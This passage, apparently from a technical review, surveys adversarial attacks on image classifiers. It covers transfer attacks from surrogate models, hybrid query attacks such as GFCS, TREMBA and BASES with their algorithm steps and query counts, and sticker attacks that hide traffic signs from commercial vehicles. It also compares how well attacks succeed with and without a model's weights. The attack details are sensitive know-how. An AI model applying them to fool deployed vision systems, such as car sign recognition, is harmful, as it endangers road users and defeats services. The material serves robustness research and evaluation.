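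All four methods remove what is specific to one model, one step or one version of the picture. Demontis and colleagues support this approach with their finding that attacks transferred better from surrogates whose loss at a given point varied less when the surrogate was retrained on different data from the same source. They therefore recommend simple, strongly regularised surrogates (regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a model's function smooth).

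*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates also transfer well. These surrogates rely more on meaningful parts of the picture, while ordinary networks rely on small, localised areas that other designs may not use. Attacks made on an ordinary surrogate can still transfer well if the target is closely related, such as a larger version of the same network.

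Published transfer rates may overstate how well all these methods work. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual way of testing them relies on an assumption that a true black-box attacker couldn't make.

### Why separately trained models agree

The angle between two models' gradients predicts whether an attack transfers, but it doesn't explain why the angle is small enough for transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) starts with the geometry. An attacker whose perturbation budget is larger than necessary can deviate from the best direction and still succeed. If a fraction α of the white-box effect is enough, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work under an ℓ2 budget. In the dog-and-cat example, α is about 0.085, so up to 139 directions work. The more such directions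 each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions in which an MNIST picture could be changed to fool one fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of the 44 fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Far fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15.

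They also measured the distance between different models' class boundaries. Along an adversarial direction, one MNIST network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original picture (in the ℓ2 norm), and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. An attacker who pushes a picture about 20% further than is needed to fool the surrogate would therefore typically fool both models.

The boundaries seem to fall in similar places because of the data. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues attacked models without a surrogate. They shifted pictures of 3s and 7s along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, which anyone with a sample of the data can compute. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

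Tramèr and colleagues also prevented transfer by changing the data. A linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can use products of pixel values, at first shared more than 60% of their adversarial examples. They then added a mark to two central pixels, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear classifier can't compute it. After training on the marked digits, each classifier was still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other, because the two relied on different features.

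Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a general explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct class well but that people don't recognise and tiny changes can reverse. A network trained for accuracy uses these patterns because they help it predict the class. To test this, they altered training pictures so that a network put them in the wrong class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, a sample might look like a dog mislabelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary pictures well, so the alterations must have contained real information about the assigned classes.

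This would explain transfer, since different networks trained on similar data would pick up the same patterns, and an attacker who reverses a pattern for one would reverse it for all. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) highlights the same study's finding that removing these features from the training data makes networks harder to fool but less accurate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) agrees that the theory explains transfer well but disputes that the features are real.

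Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study superposition as a possible reason that attacks transfer between models. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap and a change along one affects others. In small synthetic models, superposition alone was enough to create adversarial examples, and models trained on similar data developed similar overlaps.

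These explanations are compatible. Shared data could produce shared features or overlaps, which would produce similar boundaries and partly aligned gradients. The most direct evidence for the role of data comes from the experiments with class averages and marked pixels, in which Tramèr and colleagues changed the data and transfer changed with it. Those experiments used only handwritten digits. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that the relative importance of the causes varies with the type of attack. Transfer depended more on a shared underlying network for one type, and more on shared pretraining and training data for another.

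### Why attackers can't easily choose the mistake

The success rates above are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model makes any mistake. Targeted transfer, in which the second model must give the wrong answer the attacker chose, is harder. In the MetaMind experiment, larger perturbations reliably caused mistakes, but the model classified most digits as 4s and 8s regardless of what they had been, and the attacker hadn't chosen those labels.

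One reason is that a transfer attack moves the score less, and the class the attacker chooses is usually further away than the nearest wrong class. Suppose the dog picture is 200|w| from the nearest wrong class but 1,000|w| from "piano", the attacker's choice. A white-box attack that moves the score by 2,361|w| can reach either class. A transfer attack that keeps 20% of this, or 472|w|, can reach only the nearest one.

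Errors in direction also matter more for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns the picture to any wrong class, so the surrogate's mistakes about the other classes matter little. A targeted attack has to make one chosen class score highest on a model the attacker can't check. The part of the change that doesn't match the target model's gradient shifts the other classes' scores unpredictably, and any of them may end up highest.

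### Stickers on traffic signs

Commercial cars are a good test of transfer because their sign-recognition models are secret and hard to query. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent vehicle models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They designed the stickers using two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and put them on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign.

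Not every vehicle reads both signs, so Wang and colleagues had 30 combinations of vehicle, sign, attack and surrogate to test, and they made three drives for each. The vehicle recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, so the overall success rate of the attacks was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, failed on every vehicle.

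Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the shortfall comes from how the vehicles store detected signs, not from secret weights. Three of the four vehicles keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. A sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it. A hiding attack against these vehicles has to work throughout the approach, because a single detection defeats it. If the attack works half the time in each of five independent stretches of road, it hides the sign for the whole approach only about 3% of the time.

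To estimate the effect, Wang and colleagues photographed printed stickers outdoors and ran the attacks on academic detectors. They calculated the success rate both as an average over camera frames and for a system with memory.

| Attack | White-box, average frame | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average frame | Transfer, with memory | Successful combinations on vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
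| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

Averaged over the three attacks, memory lowers the white-box success rate from 64% to 19%. Attacking without the weights lowers the average-frame rate from 64% to 39%. On these numbers, memory hinders a hiding attack more than secrecy does, and with memory, secrecy lowers the success rate by only about six more percentage points. But the white-box and transfer columns involve different detectors, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of secrecy alone. With memory, RP₂ and FTE succeeded more often as transfer attacks than as white-box attacks.

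Memory helps attacks that make a vehicle detect a sign that isn't there, because these have to succeed only once. With memory, SIB's version of this attack transferred 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for hiding a sign.

Memory also can't explain everything that happened on the vehicles. Every attack on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and the only vehicle that any attack fooled was C2, which has it. RP₂ hid the stop sign from C2 when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN but not when it was YOLO v5, while SIB succeeded with YOLO v5 but not with Faster R-CNN. The choice of surrogate evidently mattered a great deal, and secrecy helps the manufacturer here because an attacker who doesn't know the model can't tell which surrogate resembles it. According to the deepfake study, a low transfer rate may only mean that the surrogate and the target are a poor match. Two surrogates are too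 few to conclude that C1, C3 and C4 are robust, and nobody has attacked these vehicles using their actual weights to see how much secrecy contributes.

The low speed of the tests may also have helped the three vehicles with memory. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gave the vehicle up to 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with about four seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independent of the other seconds, it would hide the sign for all 22 seconds in 10% of approaches and for all four seconds in 66%.

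## What changes when an attacker combines surrogates with queries?

An attacker who can query the target can test which surrogate's changes work on it, instead of guessing which surrogate resembles it. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues divide hybrid attacks, which use this feedback, into two kinds. In one, the attacker uses surrogates to guide a query-based search, by finding a better starting picture or reducing the number of directions to try. In the other, the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the surrogates, by training them further or changing how much each model in an ensemble counts.

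Researchers developed the best-known hybrid attacks between 2019 and 2022. Over that period, the number of queries needed for a targeted attack on an undefended ImageNet classifier fell from more than 10,000 per picture to about three, although the attack that needed the fewest queries also allowed larger changes to the picture.

### Starting from a failed transfer

An adversarial example that fails to transfer can still save queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) craft an example on several surrogates and send it to the target. If it fails, they run an ordinary query-based attack that starts from the failed example instead of the original picture. The perturbation budget is still measured from the original.

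In the dog-and-cat example, a surrogate that matches 53% of the target's signs moves the score by about 142|w|, short of the 200|w| needed. An attacker who continues from there pixel by pixel needs about 4,000 more queries, compared with 12,750 when starting from the original picture.

How much surrogates reduced the number of queries depended heavily on the dataset. All these attacks targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to about 13/255, adding surrogates cut the average for NES from 1,091 queries per success to 340. Nearly two-thirds of the examples transferred directly and needed only one query each. The average for the others also fell, from 1,632 to 934. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of examples transferred, and the overall average fell by less than a quarter, from 18,797 to 14,430.

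Suya and colleagues also retrained the surrogates on the target's outputs during the attack. With outputs collected by NES, retraining raised the transfer rate on MNIST from 60.6% to 76.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 65.6% to 40.7%. They suspect that the images an attack submits are too similar to train a good classifier of realistic images.

In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), Yang, Jiang and colleagues had more success on ImageNet. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (2022), Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto found that their attack on VGG-16 took a median of 30 queries with a fixed surrogate and 8 with one that learns from the target. The figure of 8 leaves out the queries spent on 1,000 other images to train the surrogate.

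### Picking the easy pictures

Some pictures take far more queries than others, so an attacker who doesn't mind which pictures get misclassified can pick the easy ones. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, the attacker first sends one transferred example for each picture, starting with those that took the fewest steps to fool the surrogates. The attacker then runs query-based attacks on the pictures whose transferred examples failed, starting with those whose scores were closest to the attacker's goal.

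In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures with AutoZOOM, a related attack that needs fewer queries than ZOO, the first success took 28 queries, compared with 15,046 for an attacker who took the pictures in random order and finished with each before starting the next. Ten successes took 78,844 queries, compared with 285,855 for the random-order attacker.

The first of these savings came from trying every picture once before using thousands of queries on any of them. The ordering can't explain it, because about three of the 100 examples transferred, so an attacker who sent all 100 in random order would expect to find one that worked after about 25 queries. Ordering did help against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, where it reduced the number of queries needed for the first ten successes among 1,000 pictures from about 101 to 20.

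The 28 queries also show 28 different pictures. A defender who watches for long series of near-identical images would find nothing unusual in them.

### Shrinking the search

An attacker who starts from a better image still has to search over every pixel value. Later attacks use the surrogates to limit which directions to search.

Suya and colleagues considered steering the search with a surrogate's gradient, but dropped the idea after finding that the gradients of surrogates and targets are almost at right angles. Lord and colleagues showed that steering works anyway, because even a surrogate gradient that is only slightly aligned with the target's is a far better guide than a random direction.

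Their attack is called GFCS, for "gradient first, coimage second", and works as follows:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current picture and take a step of fixed length along it, trimming the result to fit the budget.
2. Query the target. Keep the step if it narrows the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, and otherwise try the opposite step.
3. If no surrogate's gradient helps in either direction, give random weights to a surrogate's class scores and step along the gradient of the weighted sum. Repeat with new random weights until a step helps, then return to the gradient.

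The coimage is the set of directions in which a small move changes at least one of the surrogate's class scores. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so the third step searches at most 1,000 dimensions.

With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, GFCS fooled an undefended VGG-16 on 99.9% of 2,000 pictures, with a median of 6 queries. Each picture had a limit of 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget equivalent to a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel value. Inception-v3 was harder to fool. The attack succeeded on 98.6% of pictures, with a median of 18 queries. Without the third step, the attack succeeded on only 58.55% of pictures for VGG-16 and 38.25% for Inception-v3. Using four surrogates instead of one raised those rates to 98.65% and 80.2%, still without the third step.

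Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, had taken a different route. Their attack, TREMBA, trains a neural network to produce adversarial examples against four surrogates. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, z. The other half, the decoder D, turns z into a change to the picture:

δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

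The output of the tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every change stays within the budget. Huang and Zhang attack a new target by running NES on z instead of on the pixels. In the published version, z has 1,568 numbers, and small changes to them produce different patterns of a kind that fools the surrogates. When the chosen class was "tench", a fish, the patterns resembled scales.

With perturbations limited to about 8/255, TREMBA's untargeted attacks always succeeded against four undefended ImageNet networks, averaging 61 to 183 queries. Targeted attacks toward the class "tench" succeeded at least 96% of the time and took 853 to 1,210 queries, compared with 10,276 to 14,418 for NES on the pixels. But the attacker has to train a separate generator for each target class.

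Searching fewer numbers helps only if the smaller space contains changes that fool the target, and surrogates supply those changes. AutoZOOM also searches a compressed space, but it builds that space by learning to reconstruct ordinary pictures, without a surrogate. In the "tench" test it succeeded on fewer than a third of pictures.

### Twenty numbers instead of 150,528

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced the search to one number per surrogate. Their attack, BASES, gives each surrogate i a weight wᵢ and crafts the picture that minimises the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

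x*(w) = argmin Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(x′)

Here x′ ranges over all pictures within the budget, and Lᵢ is low when surrogate i gives the answer the attacker wants. The losses start with equal weights. If the first picture fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and crafts two new pictures, one with the weight on that surrogate's loss slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. The attacker queries the target model with both, keeps the better set of weights, and moves on to the next surrogate.

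The linear example shows why this takes so few queries. Suppose an attacker has 20 surrogates with independent errors. One matches the signs of 60% of the target's weights, and the other 19 match only 50.5% each. If all 20 count equally, following the majority sign at a budget of 4/255 moves the score by about 162|w|, less than the 200|w| needed to change the label. But the attacker only needs to learn which surrogate to trust, not all 150,528 weights, and can do that by testing one picture from each. The picture crafted on the good surrogate moves the score by 472|w| and changes the label, so the attack takes at most 21 queries, compared with about 1,700 for random patterns.

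With 20 surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255, BASES needed an average of 1.2 queries for untargeted attacks on undefended VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 networks, and succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. Targeted attacks took 1.8 to 3.0 queries and succeeded on 95.9% to 99.7% of images. Much of this success came from transfer alone, since the first query, sent before the target had returned any output, succeeded on more than 94% of images in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, the first query succeeded on 54% of images for VGG-19 and 75.5% for DenseNet-121.

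Cai and colleagues isolated the benefit of the smaller search by starting Square Attack from the same first pictures as BASES. Whenever the first picture failed against DenseNet-121, Square Attack continued from it, searching all the pixels for up to 500 queries. This combination succeeded on 83.8% of pictures, while BASES succeeded on 99.4% with at most 50 queries.

Another test, on 100 pictures, used the target's exact gradient instead of its answers to adjust the weight given to each surrogate. The success rate was about the same, so knowing the target's weights no longer helped the attacker once the search had shrunk to 20 numbers.

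The table lists results for single undefended ImageNet networks. The budgets and goals differ, so the rows don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Surrogates | What the attacker searches | Target | Goal | Perturbation budget | Success rate | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Batch, with NES | 3 | All pixels, from a failed transfer | DenseNet | Least likely class | ℓ∞, 13/255 | 100% | Average 14,430 |
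| TREMBA | 4 | 1,568 numbers | VGG-19 | Any wrong class | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% | Average 88 |
| TREMBA | 4 | 1,568 numbers | VGG-19 | Chosen class | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98.5% | Average 853 |
| GFCS | 1 | The surrogate's gradient, then up to 1,000 dimensions | VGG-16 | Any wrong class | ℓ2, typical change 8/255 | 99.9% | Median 6 |
| BASES | 20 | 20 weights | VGG-19 | Any wrong class | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 99.8% | Average 1.2 |
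| BASES | 20 | 20 weights | VGG-19 | Chosen class | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 95.9% | Average 3.0 |

Cai and colleagues also compared the methods directly on targeted attacks against VGG-19 at 16/255. GFCS, using the same 20 surrogates as BASES, needed 101 queries and succeeded on 89.1% of pictures. TREMBA needed 92 and succeeded on 89.2%, but its generator had learned from only four surrogates.

### When the surrogates don't fit

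A search that only reweights the surrogates is limited to the perturbations they can produce. If all 20 surrogates in the linear example matched only 50.5% of the target's signs, even the best weighting would move the score by about 83|w|, too little to change the label however many queries the attacker made. The slow pixel-by-pixel attack would still succeed. With the larger perturbation budget of 16/255 that BASES allows, the same surrogates would move the score by 333|w| and change the label on the first query, which would hide how poorly they match the target.

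Huang and Zhang found a similar effect on real networks with TREMBA. When they raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to about 13/255, the average number of queries for an untargeted attack fell to between 8 and 27, roughly a seventh to an eleventh of what it had been.

The surrogates in these experiments were unusually similar to their targets. They were trained on the same ImageNet data, and many had closely related architectures. The 20 surrogates in BASES included two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and another ResNeXt. TREMBA did well without such closely related surrogates on two of its targets, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, but its surrogates were still trained on the same data as the targets. The survey by Suya and colleagues places every hybrid attack that uses ready-made surrogates in the category where the surrogates' training data fully overlaps with the target's and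 the target returns all its scores. It also cites work in which attacks were much less successful when the data overlapped less.

A difference in training method between the surrogate and the target can matter as much as a difference in training data. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, examples made with ordinary surrogates transferred to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier 10.1% of the time, compared with 40.7% for adversarially trained surrogates. Against an ordinary target, ordinary surrogates did better, with a transfer rate of 63.6% compared with 18.4% for adversarially trained ones. Combining both types didn't help, because the joint attack concentrated on the ordinary surrogates, which were easier to fool. An attacker can test each set of surrogates on a few images and keep the one that works, but only if they already have a suitable set.

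The target's design also affects whether the attack succeeds. BASES has a version for targets that return only a label. The attacker first runs the attack on a stand-in, VGG-19, saves the pictures it produces, and then sends them to the real target one by one until the label changes to the chosen class. This fooled five of six undefended networks almost every time. The exception was ViT-L-16, a vision transformer, for which the first picture succeeded 18% of the time and the whole series 63%. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer.

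### How low would a rate limit have to be?

Fenaux and colleagues remark that rate limits can deal with query-based attacks. That holds up well against the Boundary Attack, which makes over a million queries per picture, but not against BASES, because a limit strict enough to stop an attacker who makes two or three queries per picture would also stop an ordinary customer who submits a few photographs. At Clarifai's 2018 price, a targeted attack with three queries would cost less than a cent. The attacker's main expense is computing, which takes only about 18 seconds per query on a single gaming graphics card.

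Lord and colleagues call it controversial whether real attackers have both suitable surrogates and the target's scores, and they take no side. The scores may matter less, since the label-only version of BASES worked without them, and the version that used scores fooled Google's commercial image service on 91% of pictures. Suitable surrogates are harder to do without. Where they are missing, or the target is well defended, the attacker again needs thousands of queries, and a limit of a few hundred would stop most attempts. TREMBA, for instance, averaged about 6,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet network and succeeded only half the time. The protection a rate limit gives therefore depends largely on how closely the models other people have published resemble the secret one, which its owner doesn't control.

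## How much less often do attackers succeed without the weights?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted undefended networks, and few of the experiments also included a white-box attack on the same model with the same perturbation budget. Measuring the gap between white-box and black-box success rates requires strong attacks of both kinds, because a weak white-box attack makes the gap look too small and a weak black-box attack makes it look too large.

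### A yardstick for attackers who have the weights

Researchers usually measure how often white-box attacks succeed with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) so that researchers wouldn't have to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench.

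Three of AutoAttack's four parts use the model's gradient. Two of these are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and trims the picture back to the perturbation budget after each one. PGD can fail if someone picks the wrong step size, so Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own. It begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress several times during a run of 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best picture so far. The full set is:

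- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the error that classifiers usually learn to reduce.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that resists rescaling (explained below), aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves it out of its tests as much less effective than the others.
- Square Attack, the random search with coloured squares, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

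AutoAttack counts a picture as a success if any of its four attacks gets it misclassified. Square is one of the four, so AutoAttack can't score below Square at the same query limit. More generally, an attacker who has the weights can always run a query-based attack on their own copy, where nobody limits or monitors the queries, so the true gap can't be negative. If an experiment finds a negative gap, its white-box attack was too weak.

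White-box attacks have often been too weak to show how vulnerable a model is. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended classifiers that had no random component. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

### Undefended classifiers

Djilani and colleagues ran untargeted black-box attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. LGV, the transfer attack that saves copies of a surrogate during extra training, succeeded 90.11% of the time, and the hybrid attacks TREMBA and BASES succeeded 89.56% and 81.08% of the time. They report no AutoAttack result for this network, but success rates cannot exceed 100%, so having the weights could add at most ten percentage points to LGV's result. With a budget of 8/255, TREMBA's success rate rises to 99.45%,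 so the weights could add at most about half a point.

The gap is this small only when attackers choose a good method. A plain momentum attack from a single surrogate succeeded 57.77% of the time at 4/255, and a universal perturbation (one pattern added to every picture) succeeded 8.89% of the time.

Some of the baselines in this study are uncertain. LGV's success rate is 90.11% in one experiment and 87.39% in another because the surrogates differed in size. Admix, which blends other pictures into the attacker's, has a success rate of 99.95% in one table and 77.90% in another, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Square's 79% appears once as its result on the undefended network and once as its result at 16/255 with twice the queries. The table for the undefended network omits Square. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, which rests on LGV and TREMBA.

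### Adversarially trained classifiers

The same attacks mostly fail against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. The table gives success rates at 4/255 for both versions of the network and for Swin-L, a much larger vision transformer that ranked first on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard when Djilani and colleagues ran their tests.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L | Swin-L, robust surrogates |
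|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | Not reported | 43.84% | 25.98% | – |
| Square (scores, 1,000 queries) | Uncertain | 16.05% | 8.65% | – |
| SignFlip (labels, 1,000 queries) | Below 40% | 4.29% | 1.65% | – |
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% | 4.40% |
| BASES (hybrid) | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| LGV (transfer) | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| Momentum (transfer) | 57.77% | 1.68% | 0.51% | 8.94% |

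On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack, which uses the weights, succeeds about 28 percentage points more often than Square and about 40 points more often than TREMBA. On Swin-L, it succeeds 17 points more often than Square. Square succeeds a little over a third as often as AutoAttack on the ResNet-50 and exactly a third as often on Swin-L. Hybrid attacks needed the fewest queries against undefended networks, but here they do much worse than Square, which uses no surrogate.

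(These success rates don't add up to 100% with RobustBench's robust accuracies. RobustBench lists the defended ResNet-50 at 34.96%, because robust accuracy also counts the many pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack.)

There is less evidence outside still images, but it also suggests that attacks are less effective without the weights. *FrameShield* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained detector of unusual events in video lost less performance under NES and another query-based attack than under white-box PGD with 1,000 steps.

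### Why adversarial training opens the gap

The linear dog-and-cat example shows how a defence can reduce the success of black-box attacks more than that of white-box attacks. With a budget of 4/255, a white-box attack moves the score by 2,361|w|, and a transfer attack that keeps 20% of this effect moves it by 472|w|. If an undefended classifier's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 400|w| from the boundary, both attacks fool it on every picture, so the gap between their success rates is zero.

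Suppose that adversarial training spreads the pictures evenly between 0 and 5,400|w|. The white-box attack reaches 2,361 of every 5,400 pictures, or 44%, and the transfer attack reaches 9%. The gap grows from zero to 35 points, even though the transfer attacker loses four-fifths of the effect in both cases. The distances are invented, but they illustrate how adversarial training removes the surplus budget that lets a poorly aimed attack succeed.

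In real networks, the transfer attacker also loses more of the effect. Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of several surrogates and targets on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of adversarially trained targets aligned better with those of adversarially trained surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. An attacker who uses an ordinary surrogate against an adversarially trained target therefore needs a larger perturbation and has a less accurate estimate of its best direction.

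### Robust surrogates

Attackers without the weights can succeed more often by downloading an adversarially trained surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues did so, the plain momentum attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.51% to 8.94%, and BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, overtaking Square. The gap between AutoAttack and the best black-box attack on Swin-L shrank from 17 percentage points to 13. Averaged over attacks and defended targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by 6.42 percentage points.

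LGV hardly benefited from the surrogate's defence, because LGV's extra training undid it. The copies of the surrogate that LGV saved had a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. GHOST is an attack that randomly varies the same surrogate without retraining it. Its variants kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%, and its success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%.

Robust surrogates do badly against ordinary targets, as they did on CIFAR-10 in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. On the undefended ResNet-50, using them lowered BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%.

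The 12.55% success rate may be hard to repeat against a commercial model, because the surrogates for BASES included Swin-B, a smaller model from the same team as Swin-L and trained in much the same way. Without a surrogate this similar, the attacker's success rate is probably between 1% and 13%, a range too wide to be much use to an owner deciding whether to rely on secrecy.

Two models equally robust to white-box attacks can also differ under black-box ones. A combination of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one did slightly better than Swin-L against AutoAttack, which succeeded on 25.48% of pictures. But BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded nearly four times as often on the combination as on Swin-L (4.77% versus 1.26%). Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network caused this, since it resembles the surrogates attackers commonly use.

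### Smaller pictures, smaller gaps

Croce and Hein's results let one compare Square with AutoAttack on many more defended models. They report accuracy before and during each attack. Dividing the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy gives the success rate on pictures that the model first got right:

success rate = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without attack

The original adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, from 2018, classifies 87.14% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to 53.10% under Square, which doesn't use the weights, and to 44.04% under AutoAttack, which does. Square therefore succeeds on 39.1% of the pictures the classifier originally got right, and AutoAttack on 49.5%, so an attacker without the weights succeeds nearly four-fifths as often as one with them. The table adds other cases, including some where this comparison fails.

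| Defended classifier | Dataset and budget | Square | Best single white-box attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 39.1% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| The same with extra data (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (2019) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 26.2% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | MNIST, about 77/255 | 10.1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
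| Discontinuous network (2020) | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 74.2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Randomised ensemble (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.6% | 40.8% | 44.7% |
| Jacobian-regularised network (2020) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity (2019) | CIFAR-10, about 5/255 | 5.2% | 100% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 result for adversarial training is typical. Croce and Hein tested 25 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and for the 13 most robust, accuracy was only 6 to 10.5 percentage points higher under Square than under AutoAttack. On ImageNet the difference was 19 points.

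A likely reason is that Square gets fewer queries relative to the size of the picture on ImageNet. Its 5,000 queries are more than one for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, but only one for every 30 of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture. The ImageNet perturbation budget is also half as large. Croce and Hein don't test either explanation, and the models differ in other ways.

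On handwritten digits, attackers do almost as well without the weights. Square matched or beat every white-box attack on all nine MNIST classifiers. A mathematical proof guarantees that the most robust of these classifiers keeps at least 93.32% accuracy against any attack within the budget. Square alone lowers its accuracy to 93.97%, so knowing the weights could help an attacker lower it by at most another 0.65 points.

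### When the weights seem to make an attack worse

Gradient masking is a defence that makes a model's gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation is an early form of it.

A network can mask its gradient just by being very confident. Write z for the network's raw scores, p for the probabilities it computes from them, and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

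∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓ zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is almost 1 and every other p is almost 0, each term is tiny, and a computer that stores numbers with limited precision may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 can cause this, although it doesn't change a single answer. The network is exactly as easy to fool as before, but an attack that moves along the sign of the gradient has no signs to follow.

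Croce and Hein's second loss, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a raw score), avoids the problem by dividing by another difference between scores. In its simplest, untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by the same number multiplies the top and the bottom equally, so the loss stays the same.

One CIFAR-10 classifier from 2019 shows how much the choice of loss can distort the gap. It classifies 81.30% of ordinary pictures correctly. Auto-PGD, which uses the weights, fools it on 2% of those when run with the cross-entropy loss, while Square, which doesn't use the weights, fools it on 41%. Comparing these two attacks gives a gap of minus 39 points. AutoAttack succeeds on 50.5%, so the actual gap is about plus 10 points.

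Masking also occurs when a network's output jumps instead of changing smoothly. In the discontinuous network in the table, each layer passes on only its largest values, so a tiny change to the picture can switch parts of the network on or off. FAB failed on every picture. The best gradient attack succeeded on 59.2%, and Square succeeded on 74.2%. When Croce and Hein gave Square 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 pictures fell to 8.0%. They had measured 18.5% with AutoAttack, so the standard white-box test had overestimated this model's robustness by about ten points.

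Carlini and colleagues take it as strong evidence of masking when an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does. They recommend comparing the two attacks image by image because averages can hide individual failures. By this test, several of the MNIST classifiers are suspect too.

### When a defence misleads only the attacker without the weights

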